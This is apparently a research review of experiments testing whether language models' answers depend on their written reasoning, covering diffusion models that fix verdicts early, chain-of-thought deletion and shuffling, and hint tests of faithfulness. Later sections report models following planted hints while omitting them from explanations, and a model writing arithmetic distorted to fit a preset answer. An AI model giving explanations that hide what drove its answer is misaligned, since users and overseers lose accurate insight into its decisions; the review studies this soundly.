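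The reversals suggest that the growing text affects the verdict, but they don't show that errors of reasoning are responsible. Devasier doesn't report masking any verdict words in this experiment, so LLaDA may have copied a label from a justification that already contained "The claim is true because". Accuracy at the longest delay was also only two claims better than always answering False, so a growing tendency to answer False could explain the result just as well. The direction of the reversals is unknown, but Devasier could distinguish the two explanations by counting the reversals in each direction. A drift towards False would turn almost all of them from True to False, while mistaken arguments should also turn some from False to True.

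Delaying the verdict also changes the justification. In an ordinary run, LLaDA writes most of the justification with the verdict already in place, and that verdict is right 86% of the time. When the verdict is held back, LLaDA has to write the justification without it and may write a worse one. Part of the fall in accuracy could come from worse justifications rather than from LLaDA relying more on the kind it usually writes.

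Diffusion models also lose correct answers without any imposed delay. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) describes answers that alternate between right and wrong during a run, including a notable share of questions where an intermediate answer was correct and the final one was not. To know whether waiting helps overall, a researcher has to count both these losses and the wrong answers that became right.

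### A delay that improved accuracy

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) counted both and found that holding back the answer helped. They turned 640 grade-school arithmetic questions into four-option problems by adding to each three wrong numbers of about the same size as the right one. The model had to answer with a single letter from A to D.

They tested LLaDA-8B, a later version called LLaDA-1.5, and Dream-7B, which its developers adapted from a left-to-right model. Each reply began as a fixed template with the words "Reasoning:", 280 blanks, the words "Final answer:" and one more blank for the letter. The experiment compared three conditions:

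1. In the free run, the model filled the blanks in its usual order, and the researchers recorded when it filled each one.
2. In the answer delay, they blocked the answer position until step 140, about halfway through the run.
3. In the matched delay, they left the answer alone and blocked one reasoning token until step 140. For each question, they chose the token that the model had filled at the time closest to the answer in the free run.

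| Model | Free run | Matched delay | Answer delay | Answer delay minus matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 13.9 points |

The matched delay controls for the disturbance caused by blocking any position. The model has to fill another position instead, which slightly changes the text used for every later prediction and might change accuracy by itself. Blocking a reasoning token did raise accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and subtracting that gain leaves the effect specific to the answer. A stronger disturbance can't explain the larger gain from the answer delay, since the matched delay disrupted the usual filling order more in all three models by Yeom and colleagues' measure.

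The 90% intervals for the differences are 1.1 to 4.1 points and 0.6 to 3.9 points for the two LLaDA models, and 11.1 to 16.7 points for Dream. The LLaDA effects are small but probably real. Dream gained much more, partly because it had more errors to correct. Compared with the free run, delaying the answer removed about a quarter of each LLaDA model's errors and about a third of Dream's.

For LLaDA-8B, delaying the answer changed the chosen letter on 7.2% of questions. It corrected 4.5% of all answers and made 1.2% wrong, and the remaining changes were from one wrong letter to another. The text written in the meantime, or the extra filling steps, therefore affected some answers. The other 93% stayed the same, which could mean that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning or that the reasoning supported the answer that was already most likely.

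Yeom and colleagues point out that their control matches timing but not influence. An answer letter may influence the rest of the reply more than an ordinary word does, so a stricter control would delay an equally influential token. They also didn't mask the reasoning. If LLaDA had written "so she pays 64 dollars" by step 140, it only had to match 64 to one of the options. The gain would then show that the answer depended on the text, but not that it depended on the reasoning steps.

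Both models filled in their answers much earlier when a template reserved a position for them. LLaDA-8B filled that position after about 2% of the run, compared with 23% when it wrote free-form solutions to competition mathematics problems. For Dream, the figures were 0.7% and 42%. The questions also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the change came from the template.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, because they changed the prompt but kept the model and questions the same. They recorded when the correct answer first became LLaDA-8B's preferred prediction on grade-school word problems. This happened in the first quarter of the run for 7.9% of questions, and for 59.7% when they added the suffix "Answer:" to mark where the answer belonged. They counted only runs that ended with the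 right answer, so these figures don't measure how often an early answer was wrong. But the figures do suggest that marking a place for the answer makes it appear sooner.

Devasier's JSON format also marks such a place. LLaDA writes the field names almost immediately, which leaves a one-token gap for True or False. It then fills the position whose top candidate has the highest probability. Only two words are plausible in the verdict gap, so one of them must have a probability of about one half or more. The first word of a justification has many more plausible candidates, so its top candidate will often have a lower probability. LLaDA could therefore fill in the verdict first even when False is only slightly more probable than True. Some of the early settling may come from the JSON format, which Devasier chose to make the verdict easy to find.

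### Why did the delays have opposite effects?

Devasier tested LLaDA-8B on fact-checking, and Yeom and colleagues tested it on arithmetic. Without a delay, its accuracy was almost the same on both tasks, at 86.2% and 86.7%. When they held the answer back until about halfway, accuracy fell to 79.2% on fact-checking and rose to 90.0% on arithmetic. A difference in starting accuracy can't explain why the delay had opposite effects.

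The task probably explains part of it. In arithmetic, the written steps produce numbers that the question doesn't contain, and the answer depends on them. Kim and No (2026) show in *The Confidence Shortcut* that LLaDA can get sums wrong when it skips such steps. In 1999 + 3001, the first digit of the sum is 5 only because a carry from the last column passes through two columns of nines. They gave the base version of LLaDA-8B a set of 200 additions in which the carry had to pass through 28 columns. It got 8.5% of them wrong when it filled in digits in order of confidence, but none when it worked from right to left. Its errors included digits that it wrote with high confidence while the columns between them and the start of the carry were still blank.

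A fact-checking justification often contains no such intermediate result. The Marlow Falls record already includes the library's reopening in June, so repeating it in the justification adds no information but gives LLaDA a chance to make a mistake. If this explanation is right, delay should do less harm, or even help, on claims that need some counting or calculation, such as the one about Biden's lead. Devasier could test this prediction.

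By the halfway point, LLaDA had also written far more text in the arithmetic task (140 reasoning tokens) than in the fact-checking task (perhaps 16 to 22 tokens of justification). A verdict based on half a sentence could easily be wrong, but incomplete text probably wasn't the main problem, because accuracy kept falling as the justification neared completion. Short outputs don't always make late answers worse, either. On competition mathematics, Yeom and colleagues allowed LLaDA-8B to fill only positions close to the first blank, which pushed the answer to the end. This raised accuracy by 9.3 points when the output had 256 positions and by only 0.4 points when it had 1,024. However, even 256 positions is four times what Devasier allowed.

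The position of the answer may also matter. Devasier's accuracy with no delay exactly equals the verdict-first result, so the verdict field probably came before the justification. If so, LLaDA had to infer the label from the text after it, whereas in the arithmetic template the answer followed the reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), LLaDA scored 69.0% on a set of arithmetic problems when the answer came last and 57.3% when it came first. Position evidently affected LLaDA's accuracy, though much less than that of the left-to-right model Qwen2.5, which fell from 91.8% to 29.4%.

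The two tasks also differ in how accurate a default answer would be. In the four-option task, always choosing the most common correct letter would score only 26.7%, so a model that defaulted to one letter would obviously lose most of its accuracy. In the fact-checking task, the same failure could be mistaken for the effect of misleading justifications.

Devasier's experiment had no matched delay as a control, so some of the damage could have come from blocking a position at all. In the arithmetic experiment, that kind of disturbance raised accuracy by less than 1 point. It would have to be far more harmful in a 64-token reply to explain a fall of 14 points. That is possible, since blocking one position for 58 of 64 steps is more severe than blocking one for 140 of 281. A matched control might be hard to build in this format, because many of the tokens that LLaDA fills as early as the verdict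 are JSON punctuation, and delaying those could damage the structure of the reply.

The task is the best-supported of these explanations, because Kim and No changed only the filling order and found that answering too early caused errors in arithmetic. No comparable experiment isolates the cause of the decline in fact-checking. Running the four-option template on fact-checking claims, with both kinds of delay, would remove the differences in length and format and leave the task as the main remaining difference.

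### How often do diffusion models answer first?

Other experiments show that early answers are common but far from universal. The clearest examples come from models allowed to fill positions in any order. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that LLaDA, when given this freedom, answered grade-school word problems at about step 17 of 128, with an accuracy of 53.4%. When it had to write from left to right, it answered at about step 84 and scored 79.0%. The free order also produced much shorter replies, so the early answers may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

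One printed run shows LLaDA building an argument backwards. The problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The correct answer is 64 dollars. By step 10, LLaDA had written "Solution: 48" and almost nothing else. By step 20, it had added the sum 30 + 18 = 48. It wrote the lines leading to 30 and 18 later, with the arithmetic distorted to fit. It multiplied 5 dollars by 6 to get the price of 8 glasses, and gave 60% of 5 dollars as 3.60. The answer had shaped the reasoning, much as the forced verdicts shaped LLaDA's justifications in the Integrity Test.

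Harder answers can take much longer. Yu and colleagues used problems in which LLaDA had to find hidden numbers in a passage and combine them with a formula. With the answer printed first, LLaDA completed it at step 10 of 256 on average when the formula was a simple sum, at step 63 when it included a multiplication, and at step 203 when it had nested operations. LLaDA assigned lower confidence to the harder answers, so it filled other positions first. It still solved only 1 of the 109 hardest problems.

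Yeom and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared the timing of the answer with that of the reasoning. They called a response answer-first if the model fixed the answer before the median token of the reasoning. On competition mathematics, the share of answer-first responses rose from 36.4% at the easiest level to 92.2% at the hardest. The two results are compatible because a hard problem can delay the reasoning even more than it delays the answer. On ordinary word problems, only 15.9% of responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share to 24.5%, although the instruction is meant to make a model reason before it answers.

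LLaDA got some word problems wrong in a free run. Making it fill positions roughly from left to right corrected 59.5% of the errors where it had filled in the answer first, but only 16.4% of the others. This suggests that early answers caused some of the errors, though Yeom and colleagues didn't control which responses were answer-first, and those questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

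A model's early answers can also be nearly as accurate as its late ones. Kim and Choi made LaViDa complete its replies in consecutive blocks of 8 tokens instead of one block of 128. The share of text still blank when the answer stabilized fell from 89.4% to 1.7%, so LaViDa had almost all of its written reasoning available instead of very little. Accuracy changed little, from 41.9% to 39.8%. The loss came from replies that contained no usable answer. Among the other replies, accuracy rose slightly, from 41.9% to 43.4%.

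## What happens in left-to-right models when the stated answer is removed?

LLaDA often settles on a verdict before it has written much of the justification, whereas a left-to-right model that reasons first has its whole chain of thought in context when it answers. But that chain usually ends by stating the answer, which the model may copy. To check for copying, researchers delete the sentences that state the answer and ask the model to answer from the rest.

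### Deleting the answer from a finished chain

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) ran this test on two model families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. One model, the generator, writes a complete chain of thought for a question. The researchers edit the chain and place it in the context of a second model, the probe, as if the probe had written it. The probe then answers the question. When the same model was both generator and probe, it was about as accurate as when it reasoned and answered in a single run.

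The experiments used eight pairings of generator and probe and three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro (academic and professional subjects), LogiQA (logic problems) and MedQA (medical exams). Each condition covered 1,500 questions.

In one pairing, a program found and deleted sentences such as "therefore the answer is C", which made up roughly 3% to 11% of the words in the reasoning chains, depending on the dataset. The deletion had no statistically detectable effect on accuracy on MMLU-Pro or MedQA, and it changed accuracy on LogiQA by about half a percentage point. On MMLU-Pro, the same pairing scored 58.3% without a reasoning chain and 84.3% with the full one, so nearly all of the 26-point gain remained after the deletion.

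Deleting whole sentences leaves no blanks to distract the model or hint at the missing words, but it can also remove reasons. The Marlow Falls justification ends, "A shutdown for repairs is not a closure, so the evidence refutes the claim." Deleting that sentence would remove half of the argument along with the verdict. Chains of thought are usually longer and more repetitive than a 48-token justification, so deleting a sentence like this would usually remove less of their reasoning.

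A chain can also state its conclusion in words that the program doesn't recognize, so Wang and Wei cut progressively more text from the end. Accuracy fell smoothly, almost in a straight line, whereas it would have dropped sharply if a closing summary provided most of the benefit. They conclude that the useful information is spread throughout the chain. That may be true of the chains as a group but not of each one, because average accuracy would also fall smoothly if every chain had a single decisive sentence whose position varied.

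### Could keywords or the topic explain the gain?

Even without a stated answer, a chain may repeat words from the correct option or mention that option more often than the others. Wang and Wei tested several such explanations.

| Change to the text | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove words copied from the correct option | Whether the probe matches keywords | Small loss |
| Replace those words with words from a random wrong option | Whether the probe follows a planted keyword | Larger loss, but the probe chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time |
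| Remove direct references to the options | Whether mentions of an option give it away | Does not explain the full gain |
| Mask 30% or 50% of the concept words at random | Whether the gain depends on particular content words | Does not explain the full gain |
| Replace the chain with a Wikipedia passage of similar topic and length | Whether any relevant text would help | Almost no gain over having no chain |

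The keyword swap is the closest of these to replacing "false" with "true" in a justification. Its low success rate shows that a planted keyword seldom decides the answer when the question and the rest of the chain support a different one. A probe will sometimes choose the targeted wrong option even without a swap, so the swap did not cause all of the 6–8%. In fact-checking, where there is only one wrong verdict, every error would look like a successful swap, so this control would need a baseline error rate to be interpretable.

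The Wikipedia passages show that text doesn't help just because it is on the right subject. But they weren't written to answer the question, so they can't show whether a chain helps through its argument or through the conclusion it suggests.

### Shuffling the chain

If the probe follows an argument step by step, changing the order of the steps should hurt it. Wang and Wei shuffled whole sentences, then single words, and then short blocks of words whose internal order they preserved. With three-word blocks, a sentence from the Marlow Falls justification might become:

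> ten weeks of that the library roof repairs City records show June 2022 after reopened on 1

Another pairing gave these results on MMLU-Pro:

| What the probe was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% |
| Chain with its words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Chain in shuffled three-word blocks | 78.3% |
| Chain with its sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Full chain | 84.2% |

The full chain raised accuracy by 34.3 points, and the same words in random order raised it by 19.7, or 57% of that gain (arithmetic). To measure how much short phrases add, Wang and Wei calculate the share of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences that blocks of n words recover:

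GR(n) = [accuracy(n) − accuracy(words shuffled)] ÷ [accuracy(sentences shuffled) − accuracy(words shuffled)]

Three-word blocks recovered (78.3 − 69.6) ÷ (83.5 − 69.6), or about 0.63, of the gap. All eight pairings recovered at least half of the gap on MMLU-Pro with blocks of two or three words. When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead of the chain, the probe needed much longer blocks, so the result doesn't just reflect a general ability to read scrambled text. They conclude that a chain helps mainly through its words and short phrases.

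Order mattered more when the answer required calculation. On hard mathematics problems, the same pairing scored 11.8% without a chain, 36.8% with the chain's words shuffled and 72.3% with the full chain. The gain from the shuffled words works out to 41% of the gain from the full chain. Some other pairings needed five-word blocks to recover half of the gap.

A chain can therefore still help after its stated answer is removed, even if the model doesn't follow the argument in order. In the masking test, if LLaDA answers False after reading a masked justification about the library, it may have followed the distinction between a shutdown and a closure, or it may have responded to the words "reopened" and "repairs", which would suggest the same verdict in any order.

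The sentence shuffle is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, though, because a sentence like "A shutdown for repairs is not a closure" conveys the same point wherever it appears, and a person could reconstruct a short argument from shuffled sentences. Shuffling the words is a harsher test, and it lowered this pairing's score by 14.6 points. Even the 69.6% may include some copying, because Wang and Wei shuffled all of the chain's words, including those that stated the answer.

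### Stopping before the answer appears

An experimenter can keep only the text before the answer first appears, instead of deleting the answer itself. Researchers do this when they pass one model's reasoning to another, to check whether the second model uses the reasoning or just copies the answer.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, researchers gave four weaker models reasoning chains from three stronger ones. They divided each chain into ten parts and showed the weaker model the first part, then the first two, and so on. The weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first. The researchers used either a number search or a language model to find the part where the correct answer first appeared. They checked 100 of the language model's decisions and agreed with all of them.

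On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, when weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer. This figure may be slightly too high, because the number search can match the right number by coincidence before the chain reaches the answer. When the weaker models could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the chain stated the answer.

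To see what helped weaker models, the researchers examined 494 partial chains that did not yet contain the answer but with which a weaker model solved a problem it had failed without help. A language model judged that 48% of these chains mainly offered a way to approach the problem and 47% contained intermediate results. The same partial chain can therefore be nearly useless to a model that has to answer at once but useful to one that can build on it. In the Reliance Test, LLaDA had to answer at once because it could fill in only the verdict.

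Correct answers that come before the chain states the answer are harder to interpret on the other two tasks. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct answers given without further reasoning came before the chain stated the answer, but the weaker models could already solve 41% to 63% of these questions using their own reasoning. On logic puzzles that ask who lives in which house and what they own, the figure was 40.1%, but by the time a model first got a puzzle right, the chain had stated an average of 82.8% of the individual facts in the solution.

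*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* describes a similar experiment with 84,396 reasoning chains from twelve models. Two small models continued partial chains, and the researchers ranked the twelve models by how often the continuations reached a correct answer. They then repeated the ranking using only partial chains that didn't yet contain the answer. The two rankings largely agreed, with correlations averaging 0.84 and ranging from 0.61 to 0.92. This doesn't show how much accuracy remained, since every model's score could fall without changing the order.

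Cutting a fixed amount off the end of the reasoning is a poor substitute for locating the answer, because the answer can appear early. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared chains of thought for 935 mathematics problems. The correct answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 26.6% of the chains that a model wrote without being given the answer. The share was 47.4% when the prompt gave the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. LLaDA's justifications in the Reliance Test resemble these answer-conditioned chains, because LLaDA wrote them around a given verdict.

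### Truncation and inserted errors

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains of thought per question. Their truncation test cut a chain short at successive sentences. In their error test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there before answering.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The inserted error changed 24% to 20%, which led the model to calculate 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

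The researchers recorded how often the answer after each edit matched the original. Their score, the area over the curve of these match rates, is roughly the average share of answers that changed.

| Task | Score after truncation | Score after an inserted error | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
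| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Neither test separates the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the stated answer. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always stated its answer in the last few sentences, so truncation removes the answer first. On AQuA, truncated chains seldom led to the original answer until the last two sentences were included, so the model could have needed either the final calculation or the answer itself. In the error test, the model writes new text after the mistake and may state a new answer there. The error then affects the final answer, but the model may still be copying the answer it just stated.

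### Why easy questions show little dependence

When a model can answer most questions correctly without reasoning, removing the reasoning can change few of its answers. Two answers to the same multiple-choice question can differ only if at least one is wrong. On ARC Easy, the model was wrong 4% of the time with reasoning and 4% without it, so its answers could differ on at most 8% of questions. On AQuA, the error rates were 57% and 72%, which add up to more than 100%, so they don't limit how often the answers could differ.

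Counting changed answers also misses effects that are too small to change a confident answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and deleting a chain cuts the odds of the original one to a third of their previous value. If its probability was 0.70, it falls to 0.44 and the answer changes, but if it was 0.99, it falls only to 0.97 and the answer stays the same. The count would include only the first case, even though the chain had the same effect on the odds in both.

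However, a model's answers can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves accuracy. Reasoning improved accuracy on LogiQA by only 1 point, yet truncating it changed many answers. The reasoning must have corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong.

The limit applies only to removing a chain, and replacing it with a misleading one can change more verdicts. LLaDA was right on 86.2% of claims with the verdict first and 89.0% with the justification first, so by the same arithmetic its verdicts in the two orders could differ on at most about 25% of claims. The misleading texts in the Reliance Test changed at least 29% of its verdicts from right to wrong. A fact-checking model may therefore seem not to depend on its justifications when an experimenter deletes them, yet still be easy to mislead with a bad one.

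### Do larger models rely less on their reasoning?

Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight tasks. They suspected that the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning. Results on addition problems supported this, since reasoning changed fewer answers as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. Bentham and colleagues later found a preference for particular answer letters, which can distort such comparisons on multiple-choice questions but not on the addition problems, which had no answer options.

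In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used a task that even the larger models tested couldn't do without writing out the steps. The model has to track a series of swaps among four boxes containing the letters A to D. Suppose the boxes read B, A, C, D after the first swap, and the experimenter changes this to D, A, C, B. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written step will continue with D, A, B, C, while one that recalculates from the start will write B, A, D, C. Because every correct state is known, the experimenter can tell which the model did.

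Xin tested 25 models on 1,800 problems with 2 to 24 swaps. These are the results for the Qwen3 models with post-training, the additional training that turns a raw language model into an assistant:

| Parameters | Followed the altered step | Followed it, where the model's own steps up to that point were right | Correct without written steps, two swaps | Correct without written steps, four or more swaps |
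|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 86% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 99.6% | 99.6% | 58% | 4% |

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so even the largest model could not solve the longer problems without its written steps. Larger models relied more on their steps, the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found. Reliance also had a 0.99 correlation with how accurately a model tracked the boxes when its steps were unaltered. Part of that correlation comes from the test itself, because a model that can't track swaps can't carry an altered state forward either. The second column of percentages reduces this effect by counting only cases the model got right before the edit.

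The two findings are compatible if a model's answer depends on the text when the model needs it, and size matters mainly because it changes what the model can do without the text. Comparing two-swap problems with longer ones in the same model would test this directly, because the largest model can solve more than half of the two-swap problems without writing anything.

High reliance also has a drawback here. The original arrangement and the full list of swaps remained in the prompt, so a model could in principle have noticed the error and recalculated, but no model returned to the correct states in more than 6% of cases. A fact-checker that behaved this way would repeat a false date from its justification even when its evidence gave the correct one.

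### The same question in eight languages

A model's knowledge also varies by language, because it was trained on far more text in some languages than in others. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this to vary a model's knowledge while keeping the model and the questions the same. They tested four models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. About half of the subjects, such as world religions, mainly required knowledge, and the others, such as algebra, required reasoning.

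In one of their four tests, they replaced a single word in the chain with its opposite and measured the fall in the log-probability of the original answer. On the knowledge questions, this fall was about 1.2 larger in Yoruba than in English. With natural logarithms, that means the replacement reduced the answer's probability by a further factor of about 3.3 in Yoruba. On the reasoning questions, the effect was almost unrelated to the amount of text available in a language, presumably because the models had to work out the answer in every language.

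The pattern also appeared in changed answers. Resck and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered in a valid format in both languages. On the knowledge subjects, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba for 80 questions and only in English for 9. On the reasoning subjects, the counts were 73 and 40.

Answers depended on the chain more in Yoruba because the altered word affected more of them, not because it affected each one more strongly. On the knowledge questions, the altered word shifted the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Models depended on the chain more in languages where they were less confident. Within a language, though, a model's less confident answers didn't depend on the chain more than its others, so low confidence can't be the whole explanation.

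The evidence has some gaps. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the valid ones may not be typical. One test that kept only the first third of the chain showed no significant trend on the knowledge questions. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning was also much weaker in Qwen than in the other models. The results still suggest that fact-checking experiments should separate claims a model could judge from memory, such as the one about Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation, from obscure claims, such as the one about the Marlow Falls library.

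### Changing the conclusion instead of removing it

Some newer models write a long draft of their reasoning and then a separate reply, which may include more explanation. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) changed both the steps and the conclusions of such drafts.

Researchers tested the reasoning steps by inserting text that relabeled the answer options or corrupted the option the model had chosen. They counted a response as faithful if the model either noticed the error and kept its conclusion, or accepted the error and changed its conclusion accordingly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the six models' average scores ranged from 46% to 58%. The wording of the inserted step made a large difference. QwQ, for example, met the criterion in 40% of cases when the relabeling appeared as an ordinary next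 step and in 69% when it appeared as a revision of earlier reasoning. The score counts both resisting an error and following it, so it doesn't measure only how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

To test the conclusions, Xiong and colleagues ended the draft with a different answer. In one version, they simply asserted it, and in the other, a language model wrote a plausible argument for it. The table shows how often four of the models gave the altered answer when they had to reply without further explanation:

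| Model | GPQA, asserted | GPQA, argued | Global facts, asserted | Global facts, argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 77% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| R1-32B | 40% | 63% | 71% | 92% |
| OR1 | 24% | 54% | 37% | 60% |
| QwQ | 12% | 28% | 13% | 19% |

The 7-billion-parameter model followed a bare assertion more often than an argued conclusion. The three 32-billion-parameter models did the opposite. Garcia likewise found that small models tend to copy a wrong final answer and that larger ones resist it. Size is not the only influence, since OR1, which is R1-32B with additional reinforcement learning, followed the altered conclusions less often than R1-32B in every column.

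Xiong and colleagues treat a low match as a lack of faithfulness, since anyone monitoring the draft would expect a different answer from the one the model gives. They acknowledge that ignoring a wrong conclusion can improve accuracy. When a model rejects an asserted conclusion, it may be relying on the draft's earlier reasoning or on its own knowledge of the question, and this test can't tell which. On the global-facts questions, which mostly require recall, a model could reject the new conclusion without using the draft at all.

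Letting the model write an explanation before answering weakened the effect of the draft's conclusion in most cases. R1-7B gave the answer asserted in the draft on 77% of GPQA questions when it had to reply immediately, but on 23% when it could explain first. The explanation changed the answer, so an experimenter who edits only the draft may miss the text that had the most influence.

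## Does dependence make a justification a faithful explanation?

Swapping or editing a justification shows whether the verdict depends on it, but people who read a justification usually want to know what led the model to its verdict. A justification can control the verdict without revealing what led to it. It can also describe the causes accurately even if it never influenced the verdict.

### A justification that leaves out the cause

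Suppose the prompt for the Marlow Falls library claim also says, "A senior editor thinks this claim is true." This makes the model lean toward True, and it writes J1, the argument that a library that shuts its doors has closed. It then answers True because of J1, which doesn't mention the editor.

A masking test could still find strong dependence, for example if the model assigned 0.85 to True after the masked J1 and 0.20 after the masked J2. The editor's remark is in the prompt both times, so comparing the two probabilities doesn't reveal its influence. The test correctly shows that J1 moved the verdict, but someone who trusted J1 would check the library's opening dates without learning that the model had deferred to an editor.

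Devasier's experiment contains a real omission of this kind. In the Amy Coney Barrett case, LLaDA disputes the date of her confirmation in its justification but doesn't mention the verdict that Devasier had already forced. Even if the false date fully explains LLaDA's second verdict in the Reliance Test, the justification is a misleading account of why LLaDA disputed the date.

### An accurate justification with no influence

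Without the editor's remark, the model might settle on False as soon as it reads in the city's record that the library reopened, then write J2, which cites the reopening. If replacing J2 with J1 wouldn't affect the verdict, the masking test would show no dependence, even though J2 names the fact that decided the verdict. Some of LLaDA's ordinary justifications may be like this, since its verdict usually settles before most of the text is generated.

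A contrast of 0 doesn't show that J2 is accurate, either. The model might have answered False by default and then cited the reopening because it was the obvious argument. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the evidence, for example by deleting the reopening from the record, and see whether the verdict changed.

Researchers disagree about whether J2 deserves to be called faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions that a faithful chain of thought must meet together:

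- Relevance: replacing a step with its negation should change the answer.
- Dependence: the conclusion must result from the stated reasoning.
- Completeness: the text must disclose every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning should follow proper standards, although they relax this condition because a model may itself reason badly.

By these standards, J1 fails on completeness and J2 fails on dependence. Resck and colleagues go further and measure faithfulness by reliance on the chain. A model that recalls an answer and ignores a corrupted step scores low on that measure, even if the original step stated the fact the model recalled.

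J2 can be faithful if faithfulness means only that a text reports what produced the verdict. Requiring dependence makes sense for a chain of thought, which people take to be the reasoning itself, but less sense for a fact-checker's justification, because people can give an honest account of a decision after making it.

### Hint tests

A hint test looks for omitted causes directly. It changes the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions the change.

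1. The model answers a question in the ordinary way.
2. The experimenter asks again in a new conversation and adds a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C.
3. If the model switches to C, the experimenter concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. A person, another model or a keyword search checks whether the explanation mentions the hint.

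Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, according to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

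*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a much larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the share of explanations that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 53.9% for hints framed as someone's opinion, the kind most like the editor's remark. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

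Young also searched the models' reasoning drafts and replies for keywords related to the hint. About 87.5% of drafts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of replies. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in their replies. Keyword counts can't establish that, because a draft may mention a hint only to dismiss it, and a reply usually leaves out most of the draft. But the gap matters in fact-checking, where the reader will often see only the reply.

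The results also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Hint tests also work on explanations that can't have influenced the answer. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) had the model answer first and then explain why. They counted an explanation as faithful only if it mentioned the hint and relied on it to justify the answer. Most explanations from both open and closed models failed. The researchers then calculated which words in the question had contributed most to the answer, and steered the model's attention towards those words while it wrote its explanation. This made the explanations more faithful without making the answers depend on them, since the model had already answered.

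Passing a hint test is only partial evidence of faithfulness. As Barez and colleagues note, an explanation that mentions the hint may still omit other causes of the answer or include steps that did not affect it.

### Can an unmentioned hint act through the text?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that when a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its explanation may only be incomplete, because a short text can't list everything that happened inside a network. They therefore reject the inference that the model's stated reasoning had no effect on its answer. Their title responds to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues.

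In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains behind a switched answer didn't mention the hint. They replaced each of those chains with an ellipsis and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% in one. These chains had some influence on the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava next sampled many chains for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and a hint from a professor, this probability was close to 0.9 with 16 chains. They take the rise as a sign that the model was using the hint all along and sometimes had no room to report it. But the probability would also rise if the model mentioned the hint only occasionally. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that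 at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. A reader normally sees one justification, so the chance that a single chain mentions the hint matters more to that reader than the chance that at least one of 16 does.

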